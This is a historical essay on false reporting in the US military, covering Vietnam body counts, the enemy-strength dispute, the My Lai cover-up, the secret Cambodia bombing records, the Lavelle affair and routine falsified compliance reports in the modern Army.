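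A shortage of weapons could mean that the dead were imaginary or that they were unarmed. Other evidence suggests that a great many were real. *Newsweek* reporters Kevin Buckley and Alex Shimkin found that one provincial hospital treated 1,882 civilians for war injuries during the operation, and that American firepower caused 76 percent of the injuries. In Buckley's article, which Montclair State University reproduces, a senior officer says that helicopter crews often caught unarmed "enemy" in open fields. Villagers told Buckley that these were farmers at work.

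One unnamed American official estimated the civilian dead at as many as 5,000, but nobody has established the true number. Hunt, who had been a brigade commander and chief of staff in the division, denied that pressure for a high count had led to mass killing. The sergeant said he knew of no direct order to shoot civilians, but he described how a helicopter would hover over a man in a field until he got scared and ran, and then the crew would shoot him for running.

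The division's commander, Major General Julian Ewell, received a promotion and a larger command. Other officers could draw their own conclusions from that.

### The dispute over enemy strength

Besides reporting inflated enemy losses, MACV estimated enemy troop strength, and in 1967 it resisted evidence that there were far more enemy soldiers than it had announced.

Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had noticed the problem in captured documents the year before. In Phu Yen province, the Americans counted 1,400 communists while Viet Cong records listed 11,000, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*. Adams argued that the national estimate might be 200,000 too low.

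In that estimate, MACV's figure for communist political workers stayed at exactly 39,175 from January 1966 until October 1967. By May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready to double it and to raise the numbers for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked the change.

MACV had been forecasting that the crossover point was near, and a jump in enemy strength would have been awkward to explain. At conferences that summer, even the lowest numbers its analysts could defend were adding up to well over 400,000, while the published figure was 297,000. McChristian's successor, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a figure higher than the one the press already had. One of those officers later published an account titled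 "Being Ordered to Lie".

MACV got around the difficulty by changing which groups it counted. In October it raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops but dropped the militia and political workers from the total, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852.

*Oral History Transcript* (Adams, 1984) describes the argument as being about whom in the South to count as an enemy. An analyst can reasonably leave part-time village militia out of an army's strength, but should then leave their deaths out of its losses too. American units went on counting dead militiamen, so MACV was subtracting people it had never included in its total.

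The pressure soon distorted the figures for regular troops too, which no change of definition could justify. MACV put North Vietnamese troops in the South at 55,744 on the day after Tet began. Within a month it had quietly raised that figure to 77,800, and by July to 93,501. Moïse thinks an honest count in January might have led people to take warnings of an offensive more seriously.

A leak to *The New York Times* made the quarrel public in March 1968, according to a Clemson University guide to the dispute. In 1982 CBS broadcast a documentary on the subject, and Westmoreland sued for libel. He dropped the case in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict.

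### How wrong was the count?

Historians have challenged both parts of the usual account, that the Army measured the war by body count and that the count was worthless.

Moïse accepts that officers exaggerated wildly but doesn't think the totals were much too high. Bombs and shells killed soldiers whose bodies nobody could reach, others died of disease, and the Viet Cong removed many of their dead. He argues that these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the false ones. The American total for 1965 to 1972 was 851,000 communist soldiers killed. Vietnam's government later gave its losses for the whole war as 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing, though such round numbers are probably rough estimates too.

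Askonas puts the error in the American figures at no more than 15 or 20 percent. He says artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of the deaths in the count, and he thinks the assessments of those deaths were careful. That is hard to reconcile with Moïse and the Pentagon analysts, who say ground troops usually couldn't count these deaths.

A total can also be accurate even when the individual reports are not. In the imaginary firefight above, the company reported 12 dead when the guerrillas had lost ten, an error of 20 percent. But only four of the 12 were enemy bodies that anyone had found.

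The Pentagon's analysts tried to estimate enemy deaths without relying on battlefield counts. They used captured notebooks, mess registers and strength reports, which are attractive evidence because a unit's cook has to know how many men to feed. From each document they worked out what share of a unit had died per month, then applied that rate to the whole enemy force. Their January 1968 study estimated that 127,400 had been killed from 1965 to 1967, against an official count of 179,100. That study had used only documents that mentioned losses, which made the death rate look too high, so a second study that October, based on 136 documents, included units that had lost nobody. The new estimate was 138,100 killed up to June 1968, about half the official count.

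This is the best evidence that the count was badly inflated, but the analysts multiplied their death rates by MACV's figures for enemy strength, which were themselves too low. If the enemy had 50 percent more soldiers than MACV estimated, and they died at the same rate, the estimate rises to about 207,000, or roughly three-quarters of the official count. The documents were also a small and haphazard sample.

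Captured communist records may provide better evidence. In the Dupuy Institute's *Captured Records* (2017), Christopher Lawrence describes a file of them in the American National Archives that was untranslated and poorly organized, and he knew of nobody who had used it. The communists' public claims are unreliable. On a poster reproduced by DocsTeach, they claimed to have killed 28,108 enemies in 1962 and early 1963, but recorded deaths for all of both years were about 10,200.

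Daddis calls it an inaccurate simplification to say that the Army relied on body counts alone. The Army also tried to measure pacification, the training of South Vietnamese troops and much else. Askonas puts the number of measures at more than 180.

The most ambitious was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967 and graded nearly 12,000 hamlets from A, for firm government control, down to E, with a separate category for those the Viet Cong ran. Officers who influenced the grades had a career interest in raising them, and the South Vietnamese government sometimes omitted hamlets it had lost. Even so, Moïse thinks the grades were probably more realistic than the body count. They did at least fall after the setback of Tet, with the share of hamlets graded A, B or C dropping from 45 percent in January 1968 to 40 percent in May. By January 1970 that share was 81 percent, but fewer than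 4 percent of hamlets had an A.

### The number, the strategy and the incentive

Captured documents suggest that the body count did not overstate enemy losses consistently. Between 1966 and 1967 the official count of enemy dead rose by 59 percent, while the January 1968 estimate based on those documents rose by only 34 percent. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, accepts that reports overstated enemy losses but calls the bias "reasonably consistent", in which case the trend would still be informative. The count was even worse for comparing battalions, because the officers who exaggerated most looked best.

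The strategy would have been in trouble even with an accurate count. Attrition works only if the other side can't control its losses, and Guernica cites an official finding that the Viet Cong chose the time and place of more than 78 percent of engagements. When their losses rose too high, the Viet Cong could avoid battle, and the North could send more men. *Crossover Points* quotes Dave Palmer, an Army officer and historian, who compared Westmoreland's task to killing a tree by "plucking leaves faster than new ones could sprout". The North was also willing to bear losses that American planners had thought would make it stop.

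The incentive distorted the conduct of officers in the field, whatever else Saigon was measuring. Askonas suggests that the figures would have remained useful if MACV had been able to gather them in secret, which is Campbell's law in reverse. Choosing a different measure would probably not have solved the problem. When American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols in 1964 by how many fishing boats they searched, the crews went where fishing boats were most common instead of where they were most likely to find the Viet Cong.

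Schwarzkopf refused to give a body count after the Gulf War in 1991. People in Washington still wanted one, so the request went to the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sayers (2022), who worked there, recalls in *Body Counts* that a busy colleague made up a figure of 100,000 to be done with the task.

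## My Lai and other false reports made to hide wrongdoing

Most officers who inflated body counts in Vietnam wanted to look successful. On 16 March 1968, officers of the Americal Division sent a false count up the chain of command that also hid a massacre. American soldiers spent that morning killing unarmed villagers in Son My, in Quang Ngai province, many of them in a hamlet the Army called My Lai (4).

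The evidence on the reporting comes mainly from an Army inquiry that Lieutenant General William Peers led from November 1969 to March 1970. *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up* (Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz, 1976) republished the main volume of the Peers Report, and the website Famous Trials reproduces its summary and findings. Peers relied heavily on witnesses' memories because the division's files held almost nothing on the affair. Six officers who had held key posts refused to answer questions, and he concluded that others had lied.

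### The count on 16 March

Company C, under Captain Ernest Medina, belonged to a temporary battalion called Task Force Barker after its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker. Barker answered to Colonel Oran Henderson of the 11th Brigade, who answered to Major General Samuel Koster, the division commander. The company expected to fight a Viet Cong battalion. It began landing beside the hamlet at about 07:30 and met no resistance.

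Company C reported one Viet Cong dead at 07:35, 14 more at 07:58 and another 69 at 08:40, for a total of 84. The soldiers had identified few of these people, if any, as Viet Cong. After 08:40 the task force recorded no more enemy dead from Company C, although the killing went on until perhaps 10:30. Peers thought that Barker's headquarters had probably stopped recording the deaths, either because Henderson had ordered an end to "unnecessary killing" or because it didn't want to draw attention to the company.

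The task force's journal recorded the 69 dead as inside the hamlet. Barker's staff passed on every other body count that day immediately, but held this one for almost an hour. The brigade's journal then recorded the bodies as 600 metres outside the hamlet and gave artillery as the cause of death. Peers found no factual basis for blaming artillery and no innocent explanation for the changed location. The likely motive, according to the chapter on suppression at Famous Trials, was to avoid questions. An accurate entry would have shown the division that riflemen had killed 83 people in one small area, captured hardly any weapons and lost nobody.

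The day's official total came from four sets of reports:

| Reported by | Enemy dead |
|---|---|
| Company C, up to 07:58 | 15 |
| Company C at 08:40, later credited to artillery | 69 |
| Helicopter gunships | 6 |
| Company B, a few kilometres to the east | 38 |
| Total | 128 |

Company B's dead included women and children, and Peers doubted that many of the 38 were Viet Cong.

The two companies captured three weapons, or one for every 43 people they said they had killed. Task Force Barker usually captured about one for every ten. Company C's only casualty was a soldier who shot himself in the foot, and after the landing nobody asked for artillery or air support, although American units in contact with the enemy almost always did. A villager told interrogators that 30 to 40 Viet Cong had left before the attack. The brigade recorded this correctly, but the division wrote in its journal that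 the villager had reported "lots of VC" in the area. The discrepancy could have been a mistake made over the radio or a lie.

Saigon sent the division a message of congratulation.

### Twenty civilians and a cancelled order

The commanders overhead could see bodies. Henderson noticed six to eight dead civilians and told Koster at about 09:30. Barker put the number at 12 to 14 that afternoon and 20 that evening. Medina reported 20 to 28 civilian deaths and blamed artillery and helicopters, but people who were with him testified that he had seen far more. Standing orders required the division to report civilian deaths to higher headquarters, but it reported none of these.

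At about 15:30 Henderson, who doubted the body count because so few weapons had been reported, ordered Company C to go back through My Lai and record the age, sex and cause of death of each civilian. Medina objected that it was late and the ground might be mined. Koster overheard the exchange on the radio, learned from Medina of the 20 to 28 dead, and cancelled the order. He later gave the same reasons as Medina, and added that helicopters were scarce and that soldiers probably couldn't tell what had killed someone. These were fair reasons to wait until morning, but neither Koster nor Henderson ordered a count the next day.

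### The helicopter crews' complaint

Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a small scout helicopter over the hamlet. He marked wounded civilians with smoke so that the infantry would help them, but when he came back from refuelling many of them were dead. He saw Captain Medina shoot a wounded woman, which Medina later said he had done in self-defence. He also saw a ditch containing 50 to 100 bodies, and his crew chief saw a sergeant firing into it. Thompson landed between advancing soldiers and a bunker full of villagers, persuaded the villagers to come out and had a gunship fly them to safety. His crew then pulled a living child from the ditch.

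Before noon Thompson complained to his company commander, Major Frederic Watke, and other airmen supported him. Watke thought they were "over-dramatizing", but he took the complaint to Barker, who commanded the accused troops. Barker later told him he had found nothing to support it. Watke believed Barker was lying but waited until 22:00 to tell his own superior, Lieutenant Colonel Holladay, who decided not to wake a general. Watke and Holladay told Brigadier General George Young, an assistant division commander, at 08:00 the next morning, and Young told Koster at about noon.

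The complaint had weakened by then. Young testified that he had heard only about a quarrel between pilots and infantry after civilians were caught in crossfire. Watke and Holladay said they had told him about the needless killing of women, children and old men. Peers believed them because they had no reason to mention the quarrel and leave out its cause, but he also thought they had given Young a muted version. Watke said he couldn't remember hearing about the ditch. Holladay, Young and Koster never sent for Thompson to question him.

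### Henderson investigates his own brigade

Koster ordered Henderson to investigate. On 18 March Henderson spoke to Thompson and, according to other witnesses, to two more airmen. He put nobody under oath and took no written statements, and his notes were later destroyed. He questioned Medina. Then he gathered 30 to 40 soldiers of Company C as they got off their helicopters, complimented them on their performance and asked whether anyone had seen civilians killed. By his account they answered with a loud "No, sir". One sergeant said "no comment", and Henderson didn't ask him why.

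Two days later, Henderson told Koster that artillery and gunships had killed 20 civilians and that only Thompson had seen anything unusual. Koster accepted this account.

Henderson's order to go back and count suggests that he wanted to know the truth on the afternoon of the massacre. By the time he had heard the airmen, he was concealing it. The findings against him published at Famous Trials include condoning or joining in the false artillery entry, lying to Koster about the scope of his inquiry, and giving Peers false testimony.

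The division asked for special reports on operations that seemed particularly successful, and on 28 March Barker sent a fabricated one. He described a battle with two Viet Cong companies that lasted until 16:30 and called the operation "well planned, well executed, and successful".

In April, Vietnamese officials' reports of several hundred deaths reached the division, along with Viet Cong propaganda that made the same accusation. Koster asked Henderson to put his findings in writing. Henderson's two-page report of 24 April left out Thompson, repeated the figure of 20 accidental deaths and dismissed the rest as propaganda. Koster told Peers that he had found this report unacceptable and ordered a formal investigation, which he and Henderson said Barker had carried out. Peers found that no report of that investigation had existed. Barker had died before Peers could question him.

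Peers thought that, at least until April, Koster and Young probably believed they were hiding about 20 accidental deaths. If so, hiding those deaths helped conceal a massacre. If they had reported the deaths as the rules required, a higher headquarters might have sent someone to investigate, and they might have learned the truth.

### How many people died

| Who made the estimate | Dead |
|---|---|
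| Peers, from American testimony | At least 175 to 200 killed by Company C; perhaps as many as 90 by Company B |
| The Army's Criminal Investigation Division | Possibly more than 400 in the whole village |
| A local Vietnamese official, 18 March 1968 | 427, including guerrillas |
| The village chief, 22 March 1968 | 570 civilians |
| The district chief, 11 April 1968 | More than 490 |

The Nation (2018) gives 504, all of them civilians. Peers's figure for Company C is best read as a minimum, because it covers only My Lai and its immediate surroundings and depends on what Americans were willing to say. The village chief's figure may be too high. He lived in exile about ten kilometres away, relied on hearsay and later played down his own number. But even the lowest figure in the table is several times Henderson's.

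### Why the cover-up held, and what broke it

Complaints about the massacre kept going to people with a reason to suppress them. Watke took Thompson's complaint to Barker, and Koster gave the investigation to Henderson, who had been flying over the village during the killing. Thompson also told a chaplain, who told the division's chaplain. The division's chaplain made informal enquiries among the division's staff and asked Barker, but nothing came of it.

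Potential witnesses kept quiet too. Many men in Company C had taken part. Medina told his soldiers not to discuss the operation while Henderson was investigating, and advised one who wanted to write to his congressman to wait until the inquiry ended. Watke also asked his airmen to stop talking about the operation, apparently because he trusted that someone would deal with it. An Army photographer, Ronald Haeberle, kept his colour pictures of the dead for himself, and the Army reporter with him wrote an article praising the task force.

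Peers found many witnesses eager to talk, and he was sure that serious questioning in the days after the massacre would have revealed the whole story.

Ronald Ridenhour, a veteran who had heard rumours of the massacre, collected evidence on his own. On 29 March 1969, by then a civilian, he sent it in letters to the secretary of defense and other officials in Washington. Nobody in the Americal Division could intercept the letters, tone them down or choose who would investigate them. The Army's inspector general had the case within a month. The Army charged Lieutenant William Calley in September. In November the journalist Seymour Hersh published the story, and the Army then appointed Peers to lead an inquiry.

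### What happened to the officers

The Army charged 14 officers over the cover-up in March 1970. Only Henderson stood trial for it, and a court-martial acquitted him in December 1971. The Army dropped its charges against Koster "in the interests of justice", then demoted him to brigadier general and took away a medal. Young also lost a medal and received a letter of censure. Another court-martial acquitted Medina of all charges, including murder.

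Calley received a life sentence for murder in 1971. His superiors cut it to 20 years and then to ten, and he was on parole by 1975. Of the 30 people Peers had listed as involved in the massacre or its concealment, only Calley was convicted by court-martial.

Goldstein and colleagues doubted that weak evidence could explain this record, given how plainly Peers had documented the cover-up. They suspected that the military couldn't judge itself, and proposed giving such cases to an outside jurisdiction.

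### Did Peers spare Westmoreland?

In The Nation, the historian Gareth Porter accuses Peers of a larger cover-up that protected Westmoreland. The Peers Report praised Westmoreland's rules for protecting civilians, and paraphrased one directive as saying that free-fire zones should exclude populated areas. Porter found the directive in the Army's archives, and the sentence continues, "except those in accepted VC bases". Son My, the place Peers was investigating, was a Viet Cong base, so the full directive allowed it to be a free-fire zone even though it was populated. A senior American adviser in the province testified that he wouldn't have considered the reported killings a war crime, because the area was a free-fire zone.

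This is a serious omission, but it doesn't show that Westmoreland's rules permitted the massacre. According to the Peers Report, the same directive also said that nobody should count as Viet Cong merely for living in an area the Viet Cong controlled. Permission to fire artillery on a hamlet also doesn't allow soldiers to shoot captives beside a ditch.

Porter's evidence on motive is weaker. Jerome Walsh, a lawyer on the inquiry, told him by telephone in 2008 that Peers had hoped to command the Eighth Army in South Korea, which would have required Westmoreland's support. Porter says Walsh told nobody else, and Walsh has since died. But Westmoreland was the Army's chief of staff when he appointed Peers, and remained his superior throughout the inquiry. So the person examining Westmoreland's responsibility was again someone in the chain of command with something to lose.

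### The secret bombing of Cambodia

The officers at My Lai hid the facts from their superiors. In the bombing of Cambodia, superiors arranged the false reports, and the president knew the truth.

Cambodia was officially neutral, but North Vietnamese troops had bases along its border. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon authorized B-52 bombers to attack them and insisted on secrecy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017) counts 3,875 missions by May 1970 and describes how officers disguised them:

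1. The crews received a briefing on a target in South Vietnam. Only the pilots and navigators learned that they would be going elsewhere.
2. On the afternoon before the raid, a courier brought the real target to Major Hal Knight at a radar station in South Vietnam, in a plain envelope.
3. Knight's radar crews worked out the new course and guided the bombers across the border by night.
4. Knight burned every paper that showed the real target. The report after the raid gave the coordinates of the original target in South Vietnam.

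The false reports still had a practical use, because the Air Force needed the flying hours and bomb totals to order fuel, munitions and spare parts. Selected officials, not including the secretary of the Air Force, received the truth through private channels.

Knight's misgivings led to two poor evaluations. He missed promotion and resigned, and in December 1972 he wrote to Senator William Proxmire, who passed the letter to Senator Harold Hughes of the Armed Services Committee. In March 1973 the committee asked the Pentagon for its records of bombing in Cambodia, and the Pentagon listed no B-52 raids before May 1970. That July Hughes questioned a general about the earlier raids, and the Pentagon admitted them within days. Knight testified that he had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions, according to American Heritage's *not frivolous mr chairman*.

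Former defense secretary Melvin Laird said he had approved a separate reporting procedure but no falsification. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, called the falsification "deplorable" and said the White House had not known of it. Under military law, a false report requires intent to deceive. General Earle Wheeler, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that nobody had that intent because the key people in the chain of command knew the truth.

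Wheeler's argument works only if deceiving the rest of the government doesn't count. The false records misled Americans, including the senators who asked for them, but not the enemy, who knew where the bombs were falling.

### General Lavelle's "enemy reaction" reports

In 1971 American aircraft could bomb North Vietnam only in limited circumstances. Fighters escorting reconnaissance flights could carry out a "protective reaction" strike on a missile or anti-aircraft gun site if it fired at American aircraft or was "activated against" them, for example by locking its radar onto a plane. General John Lavelle took command of the Seventh Air Force in Saigon that July. By winter the North Vietnamese had linked their radars, so a missile crew could switch on its own radar at the last moment and give a pilot almost no warning. Lavelle concluded that the enemy was now "activated against" every American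 aircraft over the North.

On 23 January 1972 Lavelle's aircraft bombed the airfield at Dong Hoi, and a crew radioed that there had been no enemy reaction. Lavelle said they couldn't report that. *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026) reports that his director of operations then told the wing commander to report that the enemy had fired. The form's options for enemy reaction were missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and enemy fighters. It had no box for radar, so the intelligence analysts chose anti-aircraft guns, and did the same after later raids. The wing commander sent Lavelle's headquarters a separate account of what had really happened.

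One of the analysts, Sergeant Lonnie Franks, wrote to a senator in early 1972. According to Clodfelter's *Violating Reality* (2016), the senator was Hughes, who received Knight's letter nearly a year later. The Air Force's inspector general found 28 unauthorized missions, made up of 147 flights. The Air Force removed Lavelle and at first announced that he had retired for "personal and health reasons". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force then faced accusations of a cover-up of its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 to retire Lavelle two ranks lower, as a major general.

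White House tapes later showed that Nixon had wanted such raids. On 3 February 1972 he told the American ambassador in Saigon that the military could hit missile sites, and added, "Do it, but don't say it." He also asked who would say that the enemy hadn't fired. In June, after the affair became public, he told Kissinger that Lavelle was getting "a bad rap", then told reporters that Lavelle had exceeded his authority. Laird wrote in 2007 that he had authorized Lavelle to apply the rules "liberally". The Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general’s exoneration gains new urgency* (2010) reported that R. James Woolsey, a lawyer for the 1972 Senate committee, said the new documents had convinced him of Lavelle's innocence.

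Clodfelter argues that Lavelle neither broke the rules nor falsified reports. He points out that accurate summaries of about 70 percent of the disputed raids reached Laird and then Nixon, and nobody complained. The Pentagon's chief lawyer could prove the absence of enemy fire on only one mission, the raid of 23 January.

The case is persuasive on the bombing, but less so on the reports. Nixon's recorded approval came after the first three disputed raids, which hit airfields, and the rule Clodfelter quotes covers only missile and gun sites. Laird's encouragement did come earlier, in November 1971. On the reports, the wing commander remembered an order to report a reaction "regardless of whether or not there is a reaction". Lavelle said he had meant the enemy's radar and had expressed himself badly. That may well be true, and he doesn't seem to have hidden the raids from his superiors. But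 the analysts in Thailand were still recording gunfire that nobody had reported.

An Air Force board found in 2009 that Lavelle had enough authority for the raids, and President Barack Obama backed restoring his full rank. The Senate committee refused in 2010. In December 2024 Congress raised Lavelle, who had died in 1979, by one rank to lieutenant general. In emails, the Department of Defense (2025) confirmed that this is a real advancement and will change his official record. Clodfelter is still asking Congress to restore the fourth star.

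## Routine false compliance reports in the US Army

Most false reports in the US Army concern routine requirements. An officer might report that every soldier in a company has taken a class that half of them missed, or sign to confirm a conversation that never took place. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras concluded that officers routinely tell such lies as part of their job. Both were retired Army officers who worked at the Army War College, which educates senior officers. They put much of the blame on the Army for demanding more than anyone has time to do.

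### 297 days of training in a 256-day year

Wong had advised a group of War College students who tried to list all the training that higher headquarters required of a company. They went through the directives of every headquarters from the brigade up to the Pentagon and found more than 100 separate requirements. A panel of former battalion commanders helped estimate how long each one took. A class on the benefits of an honorable discharge, for example, took about an hour a year. Wong published the totals in *Stifled Innovation* (2002).

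| | Days |
|---|---|
| Days in the year | 365 |
| Weekends, holidays and other days without training | 109 |
| **Days available for training** | **256** |
| Required training for the unit's combat mission | 254 |
| Other required training | 43 |
| **Days of training required** | **297** |

Required training exceeded the available time by 41 days, so a commander who trained on every available day could finish only 86 percent of it. Headquarters expected 100 percent. Commanders could admit to the missing 14 percent or report training that hadn't happened. Some shortened the training to fit the available time. One described pulling out a tag printed with the Army's values, telling the soldiers, "Here, live by this and you will be okay," and cancelling the class.

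The 41-day gap is an estimate. If one field exercise can satisfy several requirements at once, the real gap is smaller. But Wong also assumed more training days than the Army's own planning figure of 242 a year, which would widen the gap to 55 days. In 2012 the Army's inspector general looked at 16 locations where companies were preparing to deploy and found none where the companies could finish all their mandatory training and paperwork.

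An officer told Wong and Gerras that a commander who truthfully reports 85 percent compliance looks like a failure, because all the other company commanders "somehow managed to do it". False reports also make the requirement look achievable, so headquarters has no reason to drop it and may well add another.

### What the officers said

Wong and Gerras talked with "scores" of officers: captains at two Army posts, majors at a third, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders at the War College. The officers tended to begin with denials. One captain insisted on never having intentionally given a false report. After about 20 minutes, officers would start to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then they gave examples more freely.

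Many of the false reports concerned training. One captain described squads of nine soldiers who had to take short online courses before deploying but had too few computers. Each squad would pick its smartest member to take the course nine times and print a certificate for each soldier. Another captain's unit, in a war zone, gave its quarterly class on preventing sexual assault by radio. It called the platoons, told them, "Don't touch girls," and then reported the training as done.

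False reporting was worse for evaluations. An Army regulation required officers to meet with each subordinate they rated within 30 days of the start of the rating period and again every quarter. Three people had to confirm the meetings on a form. According to Wong and Gerras, the quarterly meetings rarely happened, and officers made up the dates, avoiding weekends. They say the Army receives tens of thousands of these untruthful forms every year, but they don't explain how they got that number.

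Inventories could be false or merely useless. A major recalled that units overseas reported every morning that they had accounted for all their weapons, although nobody ever knocked on the officers' doors to check serial numbers. Another unit could report that it had an antenna as long as it had the one plastic component that carried the serial number.

Some reports were false because of the timetable. One brigade commander had to submit a situation report on Friday, so the battalions wrote theirs on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday. The companies had to describe events that hadn't happened yet.

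Officers on the Army staff in the Pentagon knew that the figures they received were unreliable. One admitted sending in inaccurate data in an earlier job. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception". The fact that insiders knew the truth doesn't excuse the false reports, just as it didn't excuse the false Cambodia records that General Wheeler defended. This is because the Army also has to answer questions from Congress, whose members weren't party to the agreement.

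### Storyboards in Iraq and Afghanistan

Junior leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan had to make storyboards, which were PowerPoint accounts of incidents with pictures, for higher headquarters. One captain in the study had to make them for roadside bombs, but also for a donkey that fell off a mountain and a dog he had shot on the base. He had already reported each incident by voice and in writing. With as little as four hours between missions, he began saving his old storyboards and pasting from them whenever something similar happened. He admitted that these storyboards didn't show headquarters what was going on.

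A senior officer said that some units did not report contact with the enemy, to avoid making the storyboard that every contact required.

Whereas officers in Vietnam had invented enemy dead because killing was rewarded, one officer cited in the study said that real fights went unreported because making a slide was a nuisance. A headquarters that judged a district by the number of reported attacks would have thought it quieter than it was. It is unclear how often this happened, since the study gives no count and has only that officer's account.

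### Ethical fading

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who studied how people make ethical decisions, coined the term "ethical fading" for the process by which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. Through ethical fading, an officer who invents a counseling date loses the sense that signing the form is a lie, even though he or she knows that the meeting didn't take place.

Wong and Gerras describe several things that make false reporting easier for officers. Officers used euphemisms for it, such as "prioritizing" and "accepting prudent risk", or called it good leadership. The first false signature may trouble an officer, but after hundreds of forms a signature is just a way to get through the bureaucracy. Wong and Gerras think most officers would be very uncomfortable telling a superior face to face that the unit had finished its chemical weapons training when it hadn't, but less uncomfortable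 ticking a box to report the same thing. The consequences can also seem remote. A captain who had made hundreds of storyboards had no idea where they went, and imagined someone printing them out and shredding them.

Officers dealt with any remaining doubts by justifying the lie. The most common excuse was that the requirement was "dumb". Others said they were protecting their soldiers. One unit misstated the purpose of a funding request so that soldiers returning from patrol could have hot showers.

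Another captain falsified a report about a roadside bomb that had injured a platoon leader and the lieutenant about to replace him. The Army required a check for brain injury, and the captain changed how far one of them had been standing from the blast so that nobody would order an evacuation and leave the platoon without a leader. He may have been right about the danger to the platoon, but his lie is harder to excuse because it kept information about a possible brain injury from the people responsible for acting on it.

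The interviews fit ethical fading but don't test it. Some officers plainly still saw the moral problem. One preferred the word "equivocation" and didn't want to say that the practice was accepted, because that "doesn't sound good". Fear of being the only commander to report 85 percent would produce many of the same false reports, even from someone who saw each one as a lie.

### The same complaint in 1970

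The U.S. Army War College had reached a similar conclusion 45 years earlier in its *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970). According to Small Wars Journal, General Peers prompted this study of the officer corps with a private letter to Westmoreland at the end of the My Lai inquiry. The study took ten weeks and drew on questionnaires from 415 officers, about 250 of whom also took part in group discussions.

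The study called inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army" and said that officers of every rank sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general, perceived it. Reported figures for aircraft readiness, body counts and soldiers absent without leave differed from the real ones. One captain, quoted by Wong and Gerras, said it was necessary to "lie, cheat, and steal to meet the impossible demands of higher officers".

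The 1970 study put more weight on ambition than Wong and Gerras do. It described commanders who held their posts briefly, wanted a perfect record and were too busy to listen. Their subordinates gave them only good news, so the commanders didn't know enough to set realistic goals, and their next demands were just as impossible. If ambition is the main cause, cutting the number of requirements will help less than Wong and Gerras hope, because officers will still compete to look perfect on those that remain.

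The War College study warned that ordering officers to submit honest reports wouldn't solve the problem. It recommended goals that reasonable people could meet and superiors experienced enough to recognize a false report. It also predicted that the problem wouldn't correct itself, partly because the Army's future leaders would be people who had done well under the existing system.

### How far the evidence goes

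Neither study measured how often officers lie. Wong and Gerras don't say how many of their interviewees admitted to a false report, or how serious the typical one was. Their interviews would fit either an army in which most officers invent a few dates a year or one in which most falsify something every day. The War College's 1970 sample leaned towards well-educated officers with above-average records, and the study said the sample didn't statistically represent the whole officer corps.

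Wong and Gerras nevertheless wrote that Army officers lie "in the routine performance of their duties". RallyPoint's *Army's paradox* reports that some readers agreed, while others felt that the study had unfairly impugned the officer corps. The second group has a point about the wording. But many of the officers were describing their own misconduct or their own unit's, which they had little reason to invent, and officers of different ranks at different posts told similar stories. This is strong evidence that the practice was common, but weak evidence of how common it was.

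Another objection is that some requirements should be ignored. A company commander who skips an online course to prepare for combat may be making the right choice. Wong and Gerras consider whether small lies are the best available defence against an overbearing bureaucracy, but they reject the idea, partly because officers disagree about what counts as small. Some officers thought it acceptable not to report a negligent discharge, in which a soldier fires a weapon by accident. Others, particularly in the combat branches, thought such a discharge was a serious breach of discipline that a leader had a duty to report. In Wong's earlier interviews, some commanders said that even the classes unrelated to combat were valuable, but that they lacked the time for them.

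Skipping a course may be good judgment, but certifying that everyone took it hides that decision from the headquarters that could have cancelled the course.

The evidence from the Navy is more limited, but a smaller set of interviews with Navy officers found the same falsified reports and skipped training, along with exaggerated readiness for war. Some communities within the Navy seemed to follow the rules more closely or to have more money, and some commanders had built more honest units than others. If better-funded communities do report more honestly, that would support the view that impossible demands are part of the cause. Wong and Gerras also mention that the Navy suspended 30 senior instructors at a nuclear reactor school after a sailor reported an offer of answers to a written test, but cheating on an exam is weak evidence about routine reports.

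### Cutting the requirements

Wong and Gerras wanted a central authority to examine all the requirements together. They also wanted the Army to check minor matters by sampling or audit instead of asking for an officer's word, and to accept honest reports of 85 percent compliance. The U.S. Army's *Army Training and Leader Development* (2017), its main training regulation, confirmed that one headquarters office had authority over approving Army-level training requirements. This is close to their first proposal, whether or not their study prompted it.

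Larger cuts began in 2018 under Mark Esper, the secretary of the Army. In April, according to Stars and Stripes, Esper and the Army's chief of staff told commanders they could make "prudent risk-informed decisions" to cut tasks that didn't involve combat. Officers had been using almost the same phrase as a euphemism for false reports, but now they could skip some of the tasks openly. By that autumn Esper had issued 14 memos, Army Times (2018) reported. The memos abolished the inspection of soldiers' cars before holiday weekends and an online safety questionnaire for soldiers going on leave. One officer had told Wong and Gerras that people clicked through the questionnaire by choosing the expected answers.

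The workload remained heavy. A RAND Corporation study described by Army Times (2019) found that company leaders worked an average of 12.5 hours a day and spent less than a third of that time directly on their unit's training or readiness. A National Guard colonel quoted in *Army Guard and Reserve Grapple with the Time Suck of Mandatory Online Training* (2022) described shutting soldiers in with computers for a day or two, when they could have been training, "to get my numbers up".

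In 2025 the Army revised the training regulation again. The U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness* (2025) says that the number of mandatory tasks fell from 24 to 17, with six made optional and one removed. Military Times (2025) counted a fall from 27 to 16. It listed the law of war and combat lifesaving among the subjects now left to the commander's discretion, so the cuts went beyond trivial online courses. That September, Pete Hegseth ordered the services to link mandatory training directly to warfighting or to consolidate, reduce or eliminate it. In February 2026 the Army responded by requiring cybersecurity training every five years instead of annually, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

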